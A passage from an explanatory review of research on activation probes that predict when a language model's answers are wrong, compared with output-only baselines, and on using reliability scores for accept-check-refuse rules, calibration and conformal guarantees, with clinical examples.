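- They had the model review its work and try again. Retrying every time lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only when the answer really was wrong raised it by just 1.
- They blended activations from a correct attempt into a new one. An equal blend reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent.

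They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Blending replaces far more than the error signal, so the incoherent output doesn't show that the signal has no effect. And on one small set of problems, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%.

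The experiment with 12 attempts also tests how well the probe detects errors. For 88% of the problems, at least one attempt was right, so a probe that could reliably rank attempts at the same problem should have done better than choosing the most common answer. A high AUROC across different problems may therefore help decide which questions to check, but it is weak evidence that the probe can choose between two answers to the same question.

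Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, found a similar gap between predicting errors and correcting them. They had a model pause its reasoning to ask a question, and trained a probe on its activations from before and after it wrote the question. The probe predicted fairly well whether the final answer would be right. But when they used it to choose when the model should get a reply and rewrite a step, the rewrites were as likely to spoil a correct solution as to fix a wrong one. For now, a low probe score is a better reason to consult a person or another model than to have the same model try again.

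### Flagging invented names and dates

A long answer can be mostly right and still contain an invented court case or a wrong date, so a single score for the whole answer isn't much help. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as people, places, dates and citations, because a reader can check these individually.

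To get labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check each entity. The labels contain mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the system caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The probe applies the logistic formula to each token's activations, and an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. This is useful because only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Training gradually shifts from rewarding correct scores on every token to rewarding a correct highest score for each entity.

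For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87 on long answers. It rose to 0.90 when the researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. Because LoRA can change what the model writes, they added a penalty to keep its output close to the original model's. A method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers, without using activations, reached 0.71.

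With LoRA, the probe found 72% of the invented entities while flagging 10% of the real ones. Suppose 20 of the 100 entities in an answer are invented. The probe would flag about 14 of them, miss the other 6, and wrongly flag 8 real ones. A lawyer could use the flags to decide which citations to look up first, but couldn't assume that the unflagged ones were real. Obeso and colleagues say the probes aren't reliable enough for high-stakes use. When they made a model stop and decline to answer whenever a score was too high, achieving a meaningful reduction in errors meant losing about half of the correct answers.

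The probes can also miss errors that involve no invented entity, such as crediting a real scientist with a real discovery that someone else made. The researchers' labels sometimes covered such errors, but the method doesn't target them. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

The probes also worked on text from other models. When one model read another's answers, the reading model's probe usually had an AUROC within 0.04 of its AUROC on the reading model's own answers. The probe may use what the reading model has learned to check the answers. Probes on larger models did better, which fits this explanation. The probe cannot be detecting only whether the writing model had the relevant knowledge, because it has no access to that model's activations.

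### Features for known and unknown names

Some research goes further and identifies parts of the mechanism that affect whether a model answers or declines. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. Each pattern is called a feature. In symbols,

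x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

where x is the list of activations, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one input, most of the aⱼ are zero.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active much more often on one group than on the other for all four types of name. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the real film *12 Angry Men*, and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

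To test what these features do, the researchers added them to the activations of a chat model. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost every question about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. When the researchers added the "known" feature to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, the model invented an answer.

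They also found part of the reason. Certain attention heads copy facts about a name to the place where the model writes its answer. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, and adding the "known" feature increased it. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model. The researchers also had to add the features at about twice the overall size of the normal activations, so the experiments don't show how much the features matter in ordinary use.

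Anthropic found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Can't answer" features are active by default and lead the model to say it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on a question about Batkin, the model said he played chess.

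The circuit can also fail without any interference. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact it needs, the "known entity" features may suppress the default refusal, so the model makes up an answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper by other people. Weakening the "known entity" features enough made it decline instead.

This explanation is only partial, because activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

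### What a probe may be detecting

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain something that correlates with correct answers, but not what that is or whether the model uses it. The probe could itself be a Clever Hans predictor. When one of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models was asked for birth years, the correct answers that the probe scored highest were those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The probe might be measuring how famous a person is, which would work well until someone asked for an obscure fact about a famous person.

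Kadavath and colleagues raised a similar concern, that a probe might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether the model can answer it. They compared two models of about equal ability but different training data, and each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did. Both results suggest that probes can detect something specific to the model, although general difficulty may still account for much of their success.

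The signal may plausibly come from the features for known and unknown names. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. Ferrando and colleagues also found a single feature for uncertainty that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 among questions the model didn't decline. In ordinary text, this feature responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation". But these are correlations. Researchers would need a further experiment to show that a probe depends on such features, such as removing them and measuring how much the probe's scores change.

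The circuit in Claude suggests that a probe of this kind may rely on whether a name is familiar. If so, it should give high scores to wrong answers about obscure details of famous people's lives. A developer could collect several hundred questions about such details, check the model's answers and calculate the AUROC for that set alone. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, users shouldn't treat a high score as a reason to trust the model's answers about well-known people.

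## Checking whether activations add anything to the visible output

A probe that reads thousands of activations may be detecting much simpler signs of error. Models are wrong more often on hard questions and in long answers, and they often assign lower probabilities to wrong answers. If a probe relies only on these signs, a company could make the same predictions from the question, the answer and the output probabilities, including for models whose activations it can't access.

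An *output-only baseline* is a prediction, made without reading activations, of whether an output can be trusted. We can't tell much about the value of activations from a probe's AUROC until we compare it with a good output-only baseline.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers mainly use four comparisons:

- **Answer text:** a classifier sees features such as the answer's length, its format and whether it is complete.
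- **Question:** a classifier sees the question's wording, category or expected difficulty.
- **Output probabilities:** the score is how strongly the model favours its answer over the alternatives.
- **Same question:** the probe has to rank a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. A probe that only recognises hard questions would do no better than guessing.

A probe can beat every baseline separately and still add little to all of them together. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured

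gain = AUROC(output and activations) − AUROC(output alone)

Their baseline combined five sources: the answer itself, its form, its full text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. They trained a classifier on each source and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from the activations.

In one task, models had to give the catalogue code of a cyberattack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that didn't exist. Activations raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B, but there was little room for improvement, since the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its response.

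*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found a similar overlap across 14 models. Controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average, but no method that read only the output could recover the rest.

### A model that always answered yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced where a model loses information about an answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems in which it had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the others each differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not". The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

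The problems used 30 proof structures. The researchers trained a probe on 29 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.964. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that the activations contain information missing from the output.

However, a language model computes a score for every possible next token before it writes one. The *output margin* is the difference between two of these scores:

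m = score(YES) − score(NO)

If the model has to choose between the two words, it picks YES whenever the margin m is above zero. All 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES every time. The margin still had an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training.

Suppose the margin is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one. The ranking is right, but the model answers YES to both because both margins are above zero. Raising the threshold to about 2.9 changes the second answer to NO. Villuri and colleagues fitted this threshold on 29 structures at a time, which raised accuracy on the rest from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

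Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The average margin moved to nearly zero, the ranking changed little, and accuracy rose to 81%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's.

The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared in larger models:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
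| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Using the margin also avoids this problem.

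The small remaining advantage can still correct some errors. On the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong, the probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time. But the threshold depends on the prompt. When the researchers reused a threshold with a differently worded prompt, accuracy was between 63% and 83%.

Some of the probe's score came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, which made the logic impossible to check. For a cleaner test, they used false conclusions that had the same words as the true one but swapped who did what. On these, AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the activations did contain information about the logic.

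### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three situations:

| Situation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

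The smallest model's failure on the logic problems was mostly miscalibration. To test whether the method could also return a negative result when there was nothing to find, the researchers described an ant moving around a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the right answer for some other path, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct.

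The 0.6B model again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, both close to chance, so the activations added almost nothing. On paths of two or three moves, the AUROCs were 0.59 and 0.70, so the activations contained information that the margin missed, although the probe was still far from reliable.

A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because these probes detect only patterns that a weighted sum can pick up. The three situations also leave out a failure that the researchers found when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. In one version, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Moving the threshold can't fix this, and someone would need labelled examples to notice the reversal.

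### Written answers and long reasoning

The appearance of a one-word answer provides little information, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the probe wasn't relying on it. When Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, however, a classifier using ten features of the answer's length, format and completeness did as well as the probes or better. With two AI judges strictly deciding which answers were correct, the classifier's AUROC for the 4B model was 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Adding the activations to these features didn't improve the results.

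Surface features were useful because these models often failed by writing fragments or unfinished conclusions. A larger model's wrong answers may look as complete as its right ones, which would make surface features less useful. The tests covered only synthetic problems in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Keyword-based labels also made the probes look better than they were. For these labels, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the expected keywords, which depends partly on the answer's length and form. Testing on new proof structures did not reveal this problem.

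The text of a long chain of reasoning also contains clues about whether the answer is right. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two Qwen3 models on hard maths problems. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Both gaps are below 0.05, and the researchers had decided beforehand that an advantage that small would not count as evidence that a probe used information in the activations.

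They also asked what kind of failure the probe detected. They restarted the model several times from each of several points in its failed attempts to see whether it could still reach the right answer. It couldn't solve some problems even from the start. In other attempts, it could still recover until a particular step, and in others it could recover from any point.

For the 8B model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the failed attempts that one step had ruined, and to a similar share of those that were hopeless from the start. The share was only 47% for failed attempts that were recoverable throughout. The probe was therefore best at detecting failures that another try might fix, and worst at detecting those where a person or a stronger model should take over. A second probe, trained differently, did better on the ruined attempts than on the recoverable ones, so the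 first probe's weakness may come from its training rather than the activations.

No single probe located the step where the reasoning went wrong better than a simple rule that predicted a late step from the length of the reasoning alone. For the 4B model, a probe trained specifically for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. A probe's high AUROC for the final answer is therefore no reason to trust it to locate that step.

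### Separating difficulty from knowledge

Benchmarks often combine easy questions with questions about events after a model's training data ended. A probe could do well on such a mixture by detecting a recent year in the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) added a third group of questions about older but obscure facts, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for best actor. Kazei then compared each probe with the best of four baselines, which used the question's wording, its subject, its expected difficulty, and features such as length.

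For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, but 2.5 points less accurately on the obscure questions alone. Both differences are within the noise, and choosing the best of 29 layers slightly favours the probe.

Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on two other sets of factual questions, where its probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points. On one of these sets, PopQA, the advantage was 24.9 points for Llama, 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests the cause may be Llama's extra training to decline questions it would otherwise answer wrongly. But none of the four baselines used output probabilities, which might predict Llama's errors as well as the probe does.

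*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested difficulty more directly by comparing answers to the same question. It used a *looped* model, which runs the same layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens.

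That large advantage shrank on a second set of 1,164 questions, where the baseline also included facts about each question, such as the length of the proof. The baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109).

Even so, the probe detected more than difficulty. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. But a simple classifier given only the text of the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the signal was also in the text. The probe did well mainly on pairs where the wrong attempt would reach its answer first, which suggests that it was detecting how soon an attempt would answer. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it picked the right attempt in 53% of pairs, which is consistent with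 guessing.

Another way to control for difficulty is to use a different model's activations. If a second model's activations predict the first model's errors as well as the first model's own do, the probe may need only general information about the question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that they mostly did on full test sets. But the models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, so a sign that one would fail usually applied to the other.

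The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. This fits the idea that factual probes partly detect whether a particular model has stored a fact. The more sceptical *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026) found that a model could learn to predict other models' errors from their past results, and concluded that reliable confidence estimates don't depend on a model examining itself.

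### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Some researchers argue that language models have *hidden knowledge*, meaning that their activations contain right answers that their outputs don't reveal. Villuri and colleagues cite earlier research that scored possible answers to factual questions using either the output probabilities or the activations. The scores from the activations ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. For some questions, the activation scores ranked the right answer first every time, yet the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

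*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) offers evidence that probes measure more than how famous something is. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe achieved an AUROC of 0.953 in separating questions the model knew from those it got wrong in all eight attempts. Popularity alone reached at most 0.60, and question length at most 0.58. The test left out questions the model sometimes gets right, which are probably harder to classify. Neither control shows whether output probabilities would have done as well as the probe.

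Activations may be useful for more than checking answers. Central Banking's *AI models 'know more than they say'* describes research published by the Bank of England that found reading activations can give users information that prompting doesn't. In its example, a model might be unable to state the share of mortgages in arrears in Orange County, California.

Whether a model seems to have hidden knowledge depends partly on how researchers read its output. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) answer "Mostly Not". They studied 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. For each, they used 50 labelled questions to find the direction in the activations from the average wrong answer to the average right one.

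They compared this direction with two ways of reading the output. *Cloze scoring* uses the probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question. *Lettered scoring* lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and uses the probability of each letter. On three benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge, the direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of 36 comparisons but lost to the best lettered method in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

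Cloze scoring alone would therefore have shown hidden knowledge in nearly every model, while letter scoring would have shown none. Cloze scoring can underrate a right answer because the model splits its probability among many possible wordings. The 40% gap in the earlier research may partly have the same cause, although those questions had no lettered options. Researchers could test this by giving the model its unspoken answers as lettered options and checking which letter it picks.

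Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On these questions, the direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A direction found from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy. The activations therefore seem to encode that a misconception is false, even when the model's output favours it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the output did as well as the direction.

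### Using a probe on another task

A probe that is useful for one task may not work on others. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, directions from the three knowledge benchmarks were similar to each other but nearly orthogonal to those from TruthfulQA. Orthogonal directions are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change the score on the other. A probe that checks exam answers could therefore be almost useless for detecting misconceptions. Transfer also depends on the model. In Kazei's study, when probes were moved between sets of factual questions, Llama's kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the advantage collapsed for the Qwen and Gemma models.

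Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what a model's confidence measures when it leaves its training domain. They trained ten models, each with a probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. But the researchers also compared confidence with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not it is right:

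consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and log M when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

Confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but consistency on more distant ones. For example, when models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked their accuracy on new arithmetic questions but their consistency on science and medicine questions. In the example above, a model outside its training domain would probably report high confidence in its wrong answer.

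This weakens the case for using such a probe on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, because anyone with the output probabilities can calculate consistency directly. It also means we can't rely on a probe to catch the errors a model makes most confidently. Yax and colleagues tested only fairly small models answering without written reasoning, so longer answers might give different results.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) found that a model's activations represent traits such as assertiveness differently depending on its persona, which makes probes more effective under some personas than others. Probes built on the default assistant may therefore work less well when a company gives its chatbot a different persona.

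*When role playing do models believe what they say* describes a way to check whether this affects probes for truth. A model plays a historical figure such as Darwin, and the researchers compare the probe's scores on two kinds of false statements: ones that people of the time believed, and ones on the same topics that those people would not have accepted. A probe that detects only truth should score both kinds about the same. If it scores the old beliefs higher, it is partly detecting what the character would say, and the company should retest it on answers given in that role.

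## Turning a reliability score into a rule for accepting, checking or refusing

The simplest rule for acting on a reliability score is a threshold. The system accepts answers that score above it, and sends the rest to a person or declines to give them. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. *Coverage* is the share of answers the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

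Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. A threshold flags 120 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. The system accepts the 800 unflagged answers, of which 720 are right, so 90% of accepted answers are right at 80% coverage.

| Rule | Coverage | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 20% |
| Flag 200 answers at random | 80% | 20% |
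| Flag the 200 lowest scores | 80% | 10% |
| Flag 200 with a perfect score | 80% | 0% |

A stricter threshold lowers coverage (the share of answers accepted) and usually lowers the error rate among accepted answers. Plotting error rate against coverage for every threshold gives a *risk–coverage curve*. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare the real curve with that of a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, even a perfect ranking would have to accept 100 wrong answers at 90% coverage, so at most 88.9% of accepted answers would be correct.

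### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a check costs c and always finds the error, and each accepted error costs L. Checking 200 flagged answers, 120 of which are wrong, costs 200c and saves 120L, so it is worthwhile when an error costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a check. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, an error has to cost more than about 3.3 times as much as a check.

A threshold can produce a net gain and still be too strict. Suppose L is 2c, and checking all 200 flagged answers saves 240c and costs 200c, for a gain of 40c. If only 15 of the 50 highest-scoring flagged answers are wrong, checking those 50 saves 30c and costs 50c. Not checking them raises the total gain to 60c.

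For a single answer with probability p of being right, a check is worthwhile when (1 − p)L is more than c. The system should therefore accept the answer when

p > 1 − c/L

If an error costs twice as much as a check, it is worth accepting answers that are more than 50% likely to be correct. If an error costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to 90%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives for cases where costs are hard to estimate. One is to limit the error rate among accepted answers and accept as many as possible within that limit. The other is to fix the share of answers accepted and minimize the error rate among them, which suits a clinic with enough staff to check only 200 scans a day.

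### Ranking and calibration

The rule p > 1 − c/L only works if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong.

A perfectly calibrated score can also be useless for choosing which answers to check. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, giving every answer a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite example, in which every right answer scores 0.75 and every wrong one scores 0.25. These scores are poorly calibrated, but accepting only answers that score above 0.5 gives the correct decision every time, while a threshold of 0.9 would exclude every answer, including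 the right ones.

To recalibrate a score, developers collect new answers, check which are right, and compare the results with the scores. If only 70 of 100 answers with scores near 0.9 are right, the new score for that group should be about 0.7. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve to such data. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the original score goes up.

Rabanser and Papernot point out that methods like these hardly change how the answers are ranked. In the example, recalibration could help someone find the right threshold, but about 90% of accepted answers would still be correct at 80% coverage. Raising that accuracy at the same coverage requires a score that ranks the answers differently.

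Activations can provide one. Subramani and colleagues tested six language models using a measure of how good the resulting decisions are across all possible thresholds, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Output probability | Same, recalibrated | Best score from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calling software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summarising scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

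Recalibrating the output probability produced most of the improvement on all three tasks, so a company that can't read activations could still get much of the benefit.

### Language models that abstain

AUROC describes the whole ranking, but someone with a strict error limit cares mostly about the highest-scoring answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studied *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. For Qwen3-4B on trivia, its AUROC was a respectable 0.844. But many answers had an entropy of zero, including wrong ones that the model repeated every time. If 300 answers tie at zero and 45 are wrong, no threshold can get the error rate below 15% without rejecting all 300.

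On biomedical questions, none of the entropy-based scores could get Ministral-8B's error rate down to 15% unless the model answered very few questions. Adding a probe for correctness lowered the achievable error rate, but the combination was less dependable on the hardest medical questions. The tests covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The error limit also affects how large an improvement looks. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B checked its own answers to science questions. Using these self-checks instead of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens lowered the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. With errors limited to 10%, coverage rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, self-checking lowered the error rate at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and adding up the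 log-probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

A system should also abstain when it lacks evidence for an answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this by replacing the passage each question was about. On one benchmark, the paper's rule answered 3.6% to 7.6% of these questions, while a rule using semantic entropy answered most of them. On another benchmark, the paper's rule avoided such errors mainly by answering almost nothing, even when given the right passage.

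### Clinical models

Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, describe a real case like the 1,000-answer example. Their model predicted whether intensive-care patients would stay longer than 72 hours, and was wrong about 222 of 1,000. A threshold accepted 765 predictions, of which 18.4% were wrong, and flagged 235, of which 34.5% were wrong. It caught 81 errors and let through 141. Even if reviewers caught every error they saw, flagging would be worthwhile only if an error were at least 2.9 times as bad as having to do a check.

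Yu and colleagues added a score for the quality of each explanation, hoping to improve the rule. The score hardly varied between patients, so 99.4% of decisions were the same as with confidence alone. This result is weak evidence about the value of understanding a model's mechanism, because the score mostly measured the wording of the explanation and not which cues the model had used.

An overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model's accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when it accepted only the quarter of cases it was most certain about. Among those cases, it still found only 61.1% of the abnormal ones. A clinic would need to set a separate limit on the rate of missed disease.

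Some rules have more than two outcomes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI labelled 56.7% of examinations normal and left most of the others to the radiologists without a label. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it could display a warning if a radiologist using the system had judged the examination normal.

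Radiologists still read the examinations labelled normal, and found cancer in 45 of the 262,055, about 1 in 5,800, compared with about 1 in 160 among all the women. The 45 don't include cancers that the radiologists also missed. Radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" examinations when none of them saw the AI's label, and 1.3 when at least one used the system. Seeing the label may have made them less careful, but they chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of examinations could differ in other ways.

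### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal methods* use cases with known answers, called calibration cases, to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For example, a hospital might want to reject patients unlike those the model has seen. It gives every case a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest training examples, and calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as strange) / (n + 1)

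where n is the number of calibration cases. If 2 of 99 calibration cases are at least as strange as the new patient, p is 3/100, or 0.03. A patient who resembles the calibration cases is equally likely to have any place in the strangeness ranking of all 100. The chance of being among the five strangest is therefore 5%, and a rule that rejects patients when p is at most 0.05 will reject no more than 5% of such patients on average. The guarantee limits unnecessary rejections, but it doesn't ensure that the rule catches patients who really are different.

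*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model with a built-in conformal check. The check compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis, and marks the case "indeterminate" if the data fit neither group. COMPOSER accepted 75% to 86% of the periods it assessed. Two emergency departments in San Diego later adopted it. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that the deployment was associated with a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths in hospital. This fall can't be credited to the conformal check alone. The newer system described in that paper also sends cases with uncertain scores to a language model, which looks for other conditions that could explain the symptoms.

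Another conformal method produces a set of possible diagnoses that includes the right one for at least a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. This guarantee is an average over all patients, so it may not hold for those whose set contains only one diagnosis. Suppose a hospital accepts the model's diagnosis for those patients, who make up 400 of 1,000. Across all 1,000 patients, 100 sets may miss the right diagnosis, and if all 100 are among the 400, a quarter of the accepted diagnoses are wrong.

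Yu and colleagues used a related method that directly limits errors among accepted predictions. They tested 26 thresholds on calibration cases and chose the lowest one with strong enough evidence of meeting the limit. An observed error rate equal to the limit isn't enough, because luck could have made it lower than the true rate. To be 95% confident that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong, someone testing a single threshold could allow no more than about 65 errors among 800 accepted answers, even though 10% of 800 is 80.

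This can greatly reduce the share of predictions accepted. With a 20% error limit, the method accepted an average of only 15% of the predictions about long stays, while the ordinary threshold accepted 77% with no guarantee. For predictions of death, the method could guarantee an error rate of at most 10% while accepting 86% to 97%. But only about a tenth of the patients died, so predicting that everyone would survive would have given an error rate close to that limit.

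All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the calibration cases. Suppose the users of the model in the first example start asking different questions. The model still gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, but the threshold now flags only 60 of these, along with 80 right answers. The system accepts 860 answers, and 83.7% of them are right instead of 90%. No individual score reveals the change. The number of flags drops from 200 to 140, but a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement in the model.

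### When a shortcut produces high scores

A model that relies on a shortcut may give its highest scores to the cases where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. A chest tube can serve as a shortcut for this task, as it can for detecting a collapsed lung.

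Accepting only high-scoring predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But when models predicted hair colour in photographs of celebrities, using gender as a shortcut, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as a smaller share of predictions was accepted. For example, if a model gets 40 of 100 cases in that group right, and 10 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones have high scores, accepting only the high-scoring answers lowers accuracy from 40% to 25%. On the X-rays, accuracy in the worst-performing group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. When Jones and colleagues trained models to perform about equally well in every group, abstaining helped all the groups, but this training required group labels.

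### Rules based on a known shortcut

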